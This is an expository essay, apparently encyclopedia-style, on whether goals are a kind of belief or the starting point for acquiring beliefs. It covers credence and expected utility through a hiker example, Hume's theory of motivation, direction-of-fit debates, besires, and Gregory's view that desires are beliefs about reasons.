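# Beliefs and goals: whether a goal is a kind of belief or the starting point for acquiring beliefs

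## What beliefs, desires, goals and intentions are

People usually explain an action by citing the person's beliefs, meaning how she took the world to be, and her goals, meaning what she was trying to bring about. Philosophers of mind, decision theorists and epistemologists all rely on this distinction. Decision theorists use it to work out which choice is rational under uncertainty, and epistemologists ask when a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge. They disagree about how goals relate to beliefs. Some hold that a goal is itself a belief, such as the belief that something would be good. Others hold that goals come before beliefs, since an agent with nothing to achieve would have no reason to find anything out. Pettit (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Desire*, asks whether desire is "an entirely different sort of state from belief" and whether it is subject to standards of evidence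 and truth, as belief is.

A hiker comes to a fork in a mountain path, with time to follow only one branch before dark. There is a spring on one of the branches, and her confidence is 0.6 that it is on the left and 0.4 that it is on the right. There is also a viewpoint, which she thinks is equally likely to be on either branch. She treats the two locations as independent, so finding out where the viewpoint is would not change her confidence about the spring.

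### Belief and credence

To believe something is to take it to be the case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) puts it. People can be certain of what they believe, and they can believe something without thinking about it, as they usually do with the fact that they have a head. More exactly, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and that ought to change when the evidence does. Daydreams and suppositions also represent the world, but they are not beliefs, because no evidence obliges anyone to give them up.

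Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, meaning a stance towards a proposition, the thing that a sentence expresses. People can take different attitudes towards the same proposition. A hiker might believe, doubt or hope that a spring is to the left. A belief and a desire can therefore have the same content, so any difference in kind between them must lie in something other than content.

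She has a credence of 0.6 that the spring lies to the left, rather than an outright belief. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 (certain that something is false) and 1 (certain that it is true). If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the credences in them add up to 1. A creature can have credences without thinking about probabilities, or even having a language. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* allows that a credence function can usefully model the way many animals represent their surroundings, although some philosophers reserve the word "belief" for creatures that can speak.

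When the hiker learns something, she should conditionalise, which means replacing each credence with the credence she already had on the supposition that what she has learned is true. For example, she might see fresh hoofprints on the left branch, having thought such prints twice as likely with the spring on the left as with the spring on the right. Her credence that the spring is on the left should then rise to 0.75.

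### Desire, goal and intention

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so, whether or not one acts on it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but a desire can exist without this sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and will not go out to buy one. Some apparent desires are for things that no action could bring about, such as never having been born. Philosophers who define desire by its tendency to produce action can reply that these are mere wishes. Others think desire is mainly a matter of taking pleasure in the prospect of something, of its seeming good, or of its drawing one's attention.

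A goal is an outcome that an agent is set to bring about and uses to select its actions. The hiker can want water without making it a goal. In *The role of goals in belief selection*, Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) treat an agent's goals as a subset of its desires and list reasons why a desire might not become a goal, each of which could apply to her. She may believe that the desire is already satisfied, because she thinks her bottle is full. She may believe that she cannot satisfy it, because she has heard that the spring is dry in August. Or she may have a conflicting desire that matters more to her, such as getting down before dark. Either belief would stop her from making water a goal, even if it were false.

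*Intentions in the Light of Goals* treats desire as one kind of goal, which reverses the relation that Boella and colleagues assume. One author's claim about "goals" may therefore be about what another calls "desires".

Suppose the hiker does make water her goal. She still has to choose a path. She thinks the spring is more likely to be on the left, so she may come to want to go left as a means to the water, but she can want this while still weighing the two branches. An intention is a settled commitment to do something, and it ends deliberation about whether to do it. Once she intends to take the left branch, she stops deliberating about which way to go and moves on to other questions, such as whether to refill both bottles.

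Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that intentions play a role that desires and beliefs alone do not. People settle on plans in advance, sometimes between options that attract them equally, and these plans coordinate what they do later with what they do now and with what other people do. A plan can only coordinate actions if all of it could be carried out in the world as the planner believes it to be, so intentions need to be consistent in a way that desires do not. For example, Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and finish his paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

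Bratman uses this demand to separate what someone is trying to achieve from what that person intends. Imagine someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile toward a target in each. Both targets are hard to hit, and there is a reward for hitting either. The player knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Trying for both is sensible because it raises his chance of hitting one. He steers each missile by watching its target, and if he hits target 1, he does so intentionally. But if he intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry he would also intend to hit target 2, and he would have two intentions that he knows cannot both succeed. Since the player is not being irrational, Bratman concludes that he intends neither hit. Each hit is still one of his goals, because it guides his choice of movements.

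The argument depends on the demand for consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports Hugh McCann's objection that Bratman posits more intention-like states than necessary, and notes an alternative on which the demand is real but can be outweighed. The player would then rightly intend to hit each target. Even if so, the hiker at the fork has a goal before she intends to walk one way or the other, and most of what follows about goals and intentions relies only on that.

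Ordinary speakers draw much the same line between desire and intention. *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) sampled newspaper and magazine sentences and found that what people "intend", "plan" or "decide" concerned the agent's own conduct in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for what they "want", "wish" or "hope". Malle and Knobe also asked 206 undergraduates to fill in missing verbs. When a sentence presented a large charity donation as the result of Carl's reasoning, 97 per cent chose an intention verb, but only 43 per cent did when the sentence described Carl as still ignorant about charities. The students were choosing English words in a mass questionnaire, and Malle and Knobe claim only to describe the concepts people use, not what desires and intentions really are. Still, the pattern fits the hiker example, in that people tend to deliberate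 from their desires and form intentions as a result.

### How beliefs and desires combine in a choice

Decision theory makes the combination exact. Instead of stronger and weaker desires, it uses utility, a number for how much an agent values an outcome. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that motivates the agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles. Someone who turns down a fourth slice of cake because it would make her sick acts against a craving but not against her utilities, which also reflect how much she wants to avoid being sick.

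A decision problem has acts, states and outcomes. The hiker's acts are taking one branch or the other. The states are the possible locations of the spring, which must not depend on the act she chooses, and they don't, because walking left doesn't move the spring. The outcomes are reaching water and missing it, which can have utilities 1 and 0 if water is all she wants.

| | Spring on the left (0.6) | Spring on the right (0.4) |
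|---|---|---|
| Take the left branch | water (1) | no water (0) |
| Take the right branch | no water (0) | water (1) |

The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with each weighted by the agent's credence in the state that would produce it:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*.

Here P(*s*) is the credence in state *s*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* when *s* obtains. For the hiker,

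EU(left) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

EU(right) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses an act with the greatest expected utility, so she should go left. The figure 0.6 is an average, not a forecast, because she will get either the water or nothing.

If her credences stay the same but she cares only about the viewpoint, each branch has an expected utility of 0.5 and she has no reason to prefer either. If she cares about both, and the two values simply add, the viewpoint contributes the same amount to each branch, so the left branch's expected utility is still higher by 0.2. The best option is not always the one most likely to turn out well, though. The textbook describes a forager who is 80 per cent sure that a mushroom is edible. With utilities of 1 for a good meal, −100 for death and −1 for staying hungry, eating has an expected utility of −19.2 and abstaining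 has −1. The forager should leave the mushroom, even though eating it would most likely result in a good meal.

### Three questions

The formula's separate places for credences and utilities don't show that an agent must contain two sorts of state to fill them. Newton never defined "mass" or "force" but stated laws that connect them. The textbook proposes to treat credence and utility in the same way, as whatever plays the roles that the theory lays down. This leaves open what in a person plays those roles, and whether one kind of state could play both. The question of whether a goal is a kind of belief or the starting point for acquiring beliefs combines three separate questions.

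One question is whether having a goal is the same thing as having a certain belief. For example, having the goal of reaching water might just be believing that reaching water would be good, or believing that one will reach it. Showing that the goal always occurs with such a belief would not be enough, because they could still be different states. The answer may also differ from state to state. A hiker who wants water from a spring but is heading straight home does not believe that she will reach the spring, so a desire is not in general a belief that one will get what one wants. An intention might still be a belief about what one will do.

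Another question is whether anything fixes which of an agent's states are beliefs and which are goals. Behaviour is hard to use as evidence because it depends on both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out that a person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Someone with the same belief who likes getting wet will leave it at home. The hiker's left turn is just as ambiguous. She may want to reach the spring and give 0.6 probability to its lying left. Or she may want to avoid it, because the ground there is boggy, and give only 0.4 probability to its lying left. If ending up at the spring then has a utility of −1, going left scores −0.4 and going right −0.6, so she still turns left, and by the same margin as in the first case.

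The remaining question is whether goals come before the beliefs an agent acquires. In an example from Malle and Knobe, someone who wants chocolate may start to reason about where to get some. Similarly, the hiker may look for hoofprints only because she is thirsty. Beliefs also influence goals. *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007) analyses how beliefs help turn a mere desire into an intention, and the hiker could hardly have made the spring her goal without first believing that there was one. Boella and colleagues take a position in between. They assume that goals play no part in generating candidate beliefs, but argue that goals may help an agent choose among the candidates when the evidence gives no reason to prefer one. They distinguish this from wishful thinking, in which an agent believes something because it would be pleasant if true.

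Whether a goal is a kind of belief is partly independent of whether goals are the starting point for acquiring beliefs. Suppose the hiker's goal of reaching water just is her belief that reaching water would be good. That belief could still send her to search the path for hoofprints, and so be the source of her later beliefs about the spring. Goals and beliefs might also be entirely different states while many beliefs arrive without any search, as when she hears thunder she was not listening for. But if every goal is a belief, goals cannot come before all beliefs; at most, beliefs of one sort come before the rest. And if nothing fixes which of her states are beliefs, there may be no fact about whether her goal is one of them, or about which came first.

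There are five views of how goals relate to beliefs. The first is that they are separate kinds of state, because a belief should change to match the world, whereas a goal calls for the world to change to match it. This view often goes with what PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* describes as the Humean theory, that motivation always requires desire. The second is that wanting something is believing it good. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends a close variant, that wanting something is believing there is reason to act in a certain way. The third is that intending to do something is, at least in part, believing that one will do it, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on intention. The fourth comes from active inference, a theory on which agents perceive and act by reducing the mismatch between a model's predictions and what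 they observe. On this view, goals are predictions that an agent makes true. The fifth is that goals are the starting point for acquiring beliefs, because they determine which questions an agent has reason to ask. For example, a thirsty hiker has more use for a map of the springs than for a map of the viewpoints.

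## The view that goals and beliefs are separate kinds of state

The first view is that a goal is never a belief. Wanting to reach water and believing there is water to the left are different kinds of state, and the hiker will not set off until she has both. Philosophers who hold this view usually start from David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

### Hume's argument

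In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume asks what reason contributes to action. By "reason" he means the ability to find out what is true. He thinks people use it in two ways, to work out abstract relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to learn from experience what causes what. Arithmetic influences action only through judgements about causes. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts with someone to find out what sum will pay the debt.

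That leaves knowledge of causes and effects. The hiker may know that the left branch leads to a spring, but this cannot matter to her if she cares about neither walking left nor reaching the spring. On Hume's account, the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. Reasoning only directs it towards whatever will bring the pleasure or prevent the pain.

Hume then argues that reason cannot hold back a passion, his word for both desires and emotions. Only an opposing impulse could do that. If reason could produce such an impulse, it could also produce an action by itself, which he thinks he has already ruled out. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

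Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot be contrary to truth or reason because it is not a copy of anything. A belief can conflict with the truth because it is a kind of copy of how things are, and a copy can differ from its original. Hume accepts calling a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thinks the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. If the hiker learns that the spring is dry, she will stop wanting to go there, but her thirst was never a mistake. Where there is no false judgement, Hume sees nothing unreasonable even in preferring the destruction of the whole world to scratching one's finger.

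One objection to this view is that people often seem to act on cool judgement, without feeling any desire. Hume replies that people mistake calm desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, for reason because these desires produce so little feeling. He may be right, but then introspection can't settle the matter, because whenever someone reports acting on judgement alone, a Humean can suppose that a calm desire also moved them. The view therefore needs an argument about what sort of state could move a person to act.

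### The Humean theory of motivation

Modern Humeans hold that whenever people act for a reason, the reason consists of a desire for something and a belief that the action will help bring it about. They add that the desire and the belief are distinct, so a person could have either without the other.

Humeans accept that beliefs often lead straight to action. As Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (2007), anyone who came to believe that the building was on fire would immediately want to get out. Humeans think the belief has this effect only because the person also has a separate desire, such as a desire not to burn. Their opponents think that some beliefs, especially moral ones, can move a person without a separate desire.

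Hume claimed that his anger no more refers to anything else than his being "more than five foot high" does. Most Humeans have dropped this part of his account, and philosophers now usually say that desires, like beliefs, have objects. Humeans therefore need another way to distinguish the two states, and many have looked for it in what philosophers call direction of fit.

### Anscombe's shopping list

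The idea comes from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) quotes in full. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter", but the man has bought margarine. If nothing else has gone wrong, the shopper's mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing the word on his list to "margarine". The detective's mistake is in his record, and he should correct it by changing the word. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the shopper wrote his list himself, as an expression of what he intended, or his wife gave it to him as an order.

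Later philosophers applied the example to belief and desire. If the hiker falsely believes that she has reached the spring, she should give up the belief, but if she wants to have reached it and has not, nothing is wrong with her desire, and she can satisfy it by walking on. Mark Platts, whom Frost also quotes, wrote that "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit our desires". The qualification "crudely" is needed because nobody thinks that the world should change to fit someone's desire to commit murder.

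### Smith's definition and his argument

Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), avoided this problem by describing what beliefs and desires tend to do, rather than what should happen to them. A person's belief that *p* tends to disappear when she has a perception with the content that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes her to bring *p* about. When the hiker rounds a bend and sees only dry rock, she stops believing that she has reached the spring but still wants to reach it, so she goes on looking. Smith restated the definition in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994).

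According to Law, Smith had another reason for leaving "should" out of the definition. He wanted to explain what it is to judge that someone ought to do something in terms of desire, so explaining desire in terms of "ought" would have been circular.

His argument for the Humean theory runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a reason that moves her to act has a goal.
2. To have *p* as a goal is to be in a state that tends to endure through a perception that not-*p* and disposes one to bring *p* about.
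3. A state that behaves in this way is a desire.
4. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence on the same perception, and no state can tend both to endure and to go out of existence in the same circumstances. So the desire is not a belief.
5. Therefore, anyone who has a reason that moves her to act has a desire, and that desire is not a belief.

The third step is less controversial than it looks, because Smith uses "desire" very broadly. *A State of Besire* (2021) reports that when Platts objected that hopes and wishes share the direction of fit of desires, Smith replied that Humeans could count them as motivating states too. Even an opponent of Hume could agree that every action requires a desire in this broad sense. The main dispute is over the fourth step, the claim that a state that motivates in this way cannot also be a belief. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply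 to Smith published the same year as his article, argued that he had missed the central issue between the two sides and had given no argument that would settle it.

### Whether beliefs and desires behave as Smith describes

Some beliefs survive perceptions that conflict with them. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give the example of apparent puddles on a hot, dry road. An experienced driver sees the road as wet but has no tendency to stop believing that it is dry. They also describe Fred, who is sure that it will not rain even though he admits that the approaching storm clouds make rain look likely, and Jim, who will not let any appearance shake his belief that 2 + 2 = 4. It would be strange to conclude that Fred and Jim only wish these things were true.

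Desires can also disappear. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win once she sees that they are losing. Sobel and Copp argue that Sue does have this short-lived desire, even if she ultimately wants to be on the winning side, because she can be on that side only by actually wanting a particular team to win. Law adds a more serious example from the economist Amartya Sen. Women in India rated their own health more highly than men did, although their health was no better, and Sen suggested that they had become content with poor health because they knew that good care was less available to them.

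Smith says only that beliefs *tend* to go out of existence, and Law considers whether this saves the definition. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even if a particular lump stays solid because the water is already saturated. Perhaps Fred's belief is also disposed to disappear, and his stubbornness prevents it. That is plausible for Fred, but much less so for illusions. Law imagines drawing two lines on a board, measuring them to check they are equal, and adding the arrowheads that make them look unequal. He still believes they are equal, and there is no reason to think his belief has even a suppressed tendency to disappear.

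A natural repair is to require that the person accept the perception as accurate, but this makes the definition circular, because accepting a perception as accurate means believing what it presents. The definition would then be that a belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when one believes that not-*p*. Sobel and Copp argue that Smith can't avoid both problems, since people can dismiss an incoming state that is less than a belief, as the driver does, and the definition is circular if the state is a belief. Requiring that the person treat the perception as evidence against *p* doesn't help, since treating something as evidence means having a belief about it.

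They also consider leaving the incoming state unspecified, so that a belief would be any state that tends to disappear when some state with the content that not-*p* arrives. But intentions would then count as beliefs, because an intention to visit Paris tends to disappear when a desire not to visit Paris arrives. Some desires would too, since someone who becomes content with never having seen Paris tends to stop wanting to see it.

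### Whether one state could have both directions of fit

Opponents of the Humean theory often claim that some states are both beliefs and desires. Philosophers call such a state a "besire", a word that *A State of Besire* traces to J. E. J. Altham. Smith thinks the idea is incoherent, because a besire that *p* would have to both disappear and endure when someone perceives that not-*p*.

Smith's argument assumes that the state is directed at a single content. According to Law, Margaret Little argued that one state might have two contents, with a different direction of fit towards each. Suppose the hiker believes that reaching water would be good, and that this belief by itself disposes her to reach water. Seeing that she has not yet reached water does not undermine the belief, but learning that the water was poisonous would. The state therefore behaves like a belief towards the content that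 reaching water would be good, and like a desire towards the content that she reaches water. Smith's definition allows this. At most, the fourth step of his argument shows that a desire that *p* is not a belief that *p*, but the view that wanting is believing good identifies the desire with a different belief, the belief that *p* would be good.

Smith also replies that any apparent besire consists of a belief and a desire, and that a person could in principle have one without the other. For instance, an exhausted hiker might still believe that it would be good to reach water but no longer care whether she does. This is probably the Humeans' best argument here, and it does not rely on direction of fit. But it depends on how one describes the case. An opponent can say that once she stops caring, she no longer sees reaching water as good in quite the way she did, or that exhaustion is preventing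 her belief from having its usual effect.

*A State of Besire* argues that hope is a besire towards a single content. A novelist who has sold 20 copies of a self-published book may hope to win the Nobel Prize. His hope is groundless, in a way that a mere desire for the prize would not be, and it will tend to vanish when the winner is announced. Until then it can survive strong evidence that he will lose, as a desire can. The article also argues that hope is not just a belief plus a desire. Vera and Alex each have a lottery ticket, and both would like to win and think it possible but unlikely. Only Alex hopes to win. He looks forward to the draw and keeps imagining what he would buy, whereas Vera refuses to get her hopes up.

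*A State of Besire* loosens Smith's test to accommodate hope. On the looser test, a state is belief-like if it tends to give way to evidence against *p* and desire-like if it tends to persist despite such evidence. A state can count as both if it survives strong evidence but gives way to conclusive evidence. But Fred's ordinary, stubborn belief that it will not rain could also count as both, if it survives the storm clouds and gives way once he is wet. A Humean could also say that the difference between Alex and Vera is that Alex has a habit of dwelling on a pleasant prospect, which need not be a third kind of state.

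### Whether there is one relation with two directions

Frost thinks the trouble begins with the metaphor of two directions of fit. It suggests that mind and world stand in a single relation that differs only in order, so that the mind ought to fit the world in belief and the world ought to fit the mind in desire. (Some proponents of active inference think something close to this is true, and try to explain both directions by a single parameter.) Frost argues that no account of the relation keeps everything except the order the same.

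Smith's account assigns one disposition to belief and two to desire. A belief tends to disappear when a perception contradicts its content. A desire tends to endure in that situation, and it also disposes the person to act. Frost points out that this leaves room for a state that tends to disappear when a perception contradicts its content, but disposes the person to act for as long as it lasts. Smith would need a further argument to show that no such state exists.

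Accounts that use "ought" have a different problem. Every belief ought to be true, whatever it is about. But if Frost can no longer get into last year's jeans and complains that they ought to fit him, he is being petulant, because jeans cannot respond to what he wants. If anything ought to change, it is what he does. Sometimes there is no action to assess either. Anscombe imagined a man in Oxford setting out to buy shark-fishing tackle, which no shop there sold. He never begins to buy it, so there is no purchase that could be correct or incorrect.

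On Frost's reading, Anscombe was comparing a state with an event, not two kinds of mental state. A belief is mistaken if it is false, and an action is mistaken if it is not what the agent meant to do. She also gave the example of someone who says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. That person may have no false belief about the buttons and may simply have been clumsy. If Frost is right, we can learn little about desires in general from the shopping list. Janet, who craves a mango but does nothing to get one, has not made the kind of mistake the shopper makes. The shopping list example applies much better to a goal that someone is already acting on.

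### Definitions in terms of what ought to happen

Several philosophers have nevertheless gone back to explaining the difference in terms of "ought". Lloyd Humberstone proposed that believing that *p* partly consists in intending not to believe it if it is false, and that wanting *p* partly consists in intending that *p* come about. But intention is itself a desire-like state, so his proposal can explain what makes a state belief-like or desire-like only to someone who already understands a desire-like state. Frost adds that some people have desires that they disown and do not intend to satisfy.

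In *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), Alex Gregory argues that Smith's and Humberstone's definitions both fail, and that beliefs and desires differ in how they relate to reasons. People have reason to change their beliefs in light of how the world is, whereas their desires give them reason to change the world. This account gives the right result for the driver, because an apparent puddle that he knows to be an illusion gives him no reason to change his mind. A drawback is that it implies every desire, however horrible, gives some reason to act on it. Frost also objects that any account of this type assumes the difference between reasons for believing and reasons for acting, which is close to the difference it was meant to explain.

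Sergio Tenenbaum instead distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. *A State of Besire* summarises his view as holding that evidence should guide reasoning about what is the case, and a conception of the good should guide reasoning about what to do. A belief is defective if it does not respond properly to evidence, and a desire is defective if it does not lead the person towards the good. This can explain the thought that a murderous desire has something wrong with it. The problem for a Humean is that desire then has a standard of its own to meet, which Hume denied. A Humean who accepts this has moved some way towards the view that wanting something is believing it good.

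Sobel and Copp object that all such definitions get the order of explanation wrong. Beliefs ought to respond to evidence because of what beliefs already are, just as murder is wrong because of what distinguishes it from other killings. Saying that a belief ought to be true while a desire need only be satisfied doesn't help, because the definition would then have to explain the difference between being true and being satisfied.

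Even a successful definition of this kind might not help the Humean theory. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) argues against Sobel and Copp that such a reading rescues the metaphor, but concedes that Kantians, who think that reason can move people to act without help from desire, could accept it too. Law explains that Smith's fourth step would no longer follow, because although a state cannot both endure and disappear, a person can be in a state that they ought to give up for one kind of reason and ought to keep for another. In Law's example, a person offered a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall would have good evidence against the belief and a good practical reason to hold it. The belief is not a besire, since it does not dispose anyone to go and find pixies. But the example shows that a conflict between two "oughts" is not a contradiction,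 so Humeans cannot rule out besires in this way.

### What remains without a definition

Belief and desire may differ even if no formula sums up the difference. Sobel and Copp think that each probably plays a variety of roles, and Smith himself, in a note that Frost discusses, recommends talking about packages of dispositions. One difference is in the inferences they support. If the hiker believes that she will drink from the spring, and that drinking from it will make her hands cold, she should conclude that her hands will be cold. But if she wants to drink from it and has the same belief about her hands, she need not want cold hands. The two states also respond differently to evidence, since the hoofprints change her credence about the spring without changing how much she values water.

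Circularity matters less on this approach, because a theory that treats belief and desire as Newton treated mass and force can also include perception. But a list of the roles that beliefs and desires typically play does not rule out a state that plays some of each. The list supports the claim that the hiker's desire for water is a different state from her belief about where the spring is, but not the stronger claim that her desire differs from all her beliefs, including the belief that water would be good.

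Hume also claimed that desires are beyond rational criticism. This is separable from his claim about what moves people to act, and Smith has long accepted only the claim about motivation. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) asks again whether reason can criticise an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. He thinks people are open to criticism if their intrinsic desires do not form a coherent and unified set. But two people could each have a coherent set and want quite different things.

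In 1994 Smith argued that ideally rational people would all end up with the same intrinsic desires, because argument would lead them to the same beliefs about what is desirable and their desires would follow. He now thinks this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider everything the other has to say and still end up with opposed moral views and correspondingly opposed desires. To decide which of them had reasoned ideally, we would need to know which starting points were credible. That depends on what is really desirable, which is what the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish.

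Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for what makes a good one. A parasite lives off its host, so a better parasite does this more successfully. Agents form beliefs about means and act on them to satisfy their desires, and the best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do. An agent's own later desires, or other people's desires, could get in the way of this. Smith concludes that ideal agents would all want everyone to have the abilities needed to learn about means and satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. Someone who lacks these two desires is open to criticism, whatever else she wants. The hiker can still decide for herself whether to care more about water or the view.

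A Humean could agree that a person without these desires is a worse agent by this standard but deny that she has made any error of reasoning, just as a parasite that starves has made none. Smith also postpones the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. If he is right, though, a desire can be open to rational criticism without being a belief or resting on a false one. Hume would still be right that nobody acts without a desire, but the fact that desires are not copies of anything would not show that they are beyond criticism.

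## The view that to want something is to believe it good

If a desire were itself a belief, it would be open to rational criticism. Philosophers who defend the view that desires are beliefs can draw on the old claim that people pursue what seems good to them. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, cites versions of this claim in Plato, Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas and Kant.

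### The guise of the good

Aristotle held that people desire and wish for what is good or appears good to them (quoted in Archer 2013, *The Rational Significance of Desire*). Medieval philosophers turned this into the slogan that whatever people want, they want "under the guise of the good". What they want need only seem good in some respect. The hiker may want to lie down in the shade because it would be restful, even though she thinks stopping would be a mistake with so little daylight left.

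The slogan is weaker than the claim that a desire is a belief. If it is true, no one wants something without seeing some good in it, but someone could still see good in a thing and not want it. It also leaves open whether seeing good in something means believing that it is good.

Anscombe and Donald Davidson took up the thesis in the twentieth century, and critics soon objected. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), complained that the agent in such theories is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he sees some value in it. His counterexample was Satan, who wants to do things because they are bad. Michael Stocker described a person who, in a fit of guilt, wants his life to go worse. As Orsi explains in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams thought that getting from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step".

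### Gregory's version

The fullest modern defence of the view that desires are beliefs is Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021). He had already stated the central claim in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*:

To desire to φ is to believe that you have normative reason to φ.

Here φ stands for any action, and a normative reason is something that counts in favour of an action. On this view, if Gregory wants to read Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, his wanting to read it is his believing that he has a reason to, perhaps that it would be fun. The reason need not be moral, and he need not think it outweighs his reasons for doing something else. The book extends the account to desires for states of affairs: wanting something to be the case is believing that one has a reason to bring it about.

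The belief must also be about one's own reasons. Gregory (2017), in *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*, points out that if I really think I ought to go to Sweden, I must be somewhat inclined to go. But I can think you ought to go and still hope you stay home.

The view can accommodate Satan more easily if it is about reasons rather than goodness, since he presumably believes that he has reasons to do bad things. The guilty person can likewise believe that there are reasons for his life to go worse. Gregory notes in *The Guise of Reasons* that Velleman himself seems to accept something like this version. But if "Satan sees a reason to do it" comes to mean no more than "Satan wants to do it", the theory would be true but empty. To avoid this, Gregory needs beliefs about reasons to explain things about desire that would otherwise be puzzling.

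### What the identity would explain

One puzzle about motivation comes from three plausible claims: a judgement about what one has reason to do is a belief, such a judgement can move a person to act, and only desires can move a person to act. These claims can all be true if the judgement is both a belief and a desire, but not if no desire is a belief.

Some people seem to act on such judgements without the desire. In one of Gregory's examples, Tabatha has terrible teeth and knows she should see the dentist, but insists that she doesn't want to. Yet she might ring the surgery and sincerely say that she wants an appointment. Gregory concludes that she does want to go, but doesn't want the pain. Milona, in a review of *Desire as Belief* in *Mind*, offers a harder case. Kunal is exhausted and says that he doesn't much want to help at the soup kitchen, but that he thinks he has most reason to,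 so he goes. He admits to some desire to help, but says that he went because of his judgement. Gregory can insist that a desire must have moved him, and Milona grants that a single explanation of all motivation would be simpler. But a reader who already doubts that desires are beliefs has little reason to reject Kunal's explanation of why he went.

If wanting something is believing it good, that would also explain why argument can change what people want. Someone who wants to vote Conservative may rationally stop wanting to when she learns that there are no good reasons to do so. If a friend offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. A Humean will reply that argument only changes desires for means to some further end. Gregory answers in the book that many desires are not clearly for a means or for an end.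 Most people want to be healthy without having settled whether they want it for its own sake or as a means, and reasoning may settle which. This shows that reasoning can affect more than the choice of means, but not that it could make someone want a thing for its own sake if she had been indifferent to it before.

Gregory's other main argument is about rationality. A man who keeps betting on horses looks foolish until he explains that he wants to find out how bookmakers treat regular customers. In *Why Do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, Gregory (2018) asks why citing a desire makes an action look rational. If a desire were merely a disposition to act, acting on it would be no more rational than squinting in bright light, which people are also disposed to do. Gregory appeals instead to his version of the enkratic principle, that rationality favours doing something to the extent that you believe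 you have reason to do it. If a desire is a belief that you have reason to do something, this principle explains why rationality favours acting on it.

This argument assumes that desires make actions rational, but Archer denies that anyone has established this. He holds that a desire selects one course of action over another, but may have no more rational authority than a coin toss.

All these explanations require a single state both to respond to evidence and to move its owner to act. Like Margaret Little, Gregory defends this by giving the state a different direction of fit towards each of two propositions. The hiker's state fits like a belief towards the proposition that she has a reason to drink, and like a desire towards the proposition that she drinks. He compares the words "belief" and "desire" to two names for the same multi-purpose penknife, each drawing attention to a different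 feature.

### Animals and infants

Cats and very young children can want milk, but it is hard to credit them with beliefs about what they have reason to do. Gregory thinks a defender of the view could say that the cat does have such beliefs in a minimal form. After all, people say that it wants milk even though it may not know that milk comes from mammals. Or a defender could say that the cat has only drives, not desires. People also say that a car doesn't want to start, and a theory of desire doesn't have to account for that. The first answer may suit some animals, such as chimpanzees, while the second may suit others, such as salmon.

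The book leans towards the view that many animals have only states that approximate beliefs about reasons. According to Milona, Gregory holds that a state counts as a belief about reasons because of the role it plays. Such a belief responds to reasoning about means and to beliefs about what is good, and it leads to further beliefs about reasons. Gregory also denies that people have a layer of primitive desires like those of other animals, because he thinks the ability to reason changes the rest of a person's mental life.

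Gregory's position is consistent, but it requires him to say that different kinds of state are at work when a thirsty toddler and a thirsty adult reach for the same cup, although one explanation seems to fit both. His answer also limits what his theory shows about goals. A cat stalking a bird has a goal, because it selects its movements by the outcome it is set to bring about. If the cat has no beliefs about reasons, then some goals are not beliefs of this kind, even if every human desire is.

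### Thirst and cravings

One objection is that people seem to get thirsty and hungry whatever they believe. Gregory replies that the word "hunger" covers both a feeling, mostly in the abdomen, and a desire to eat. A person can have one without the other. People often want dessert when they are no longer hungry, and someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat. The hiker's dry throat is a feeling, not a belief, but she normally believes it gives her a reason to drink, and Gregory identifies her desire to drink with that belief.

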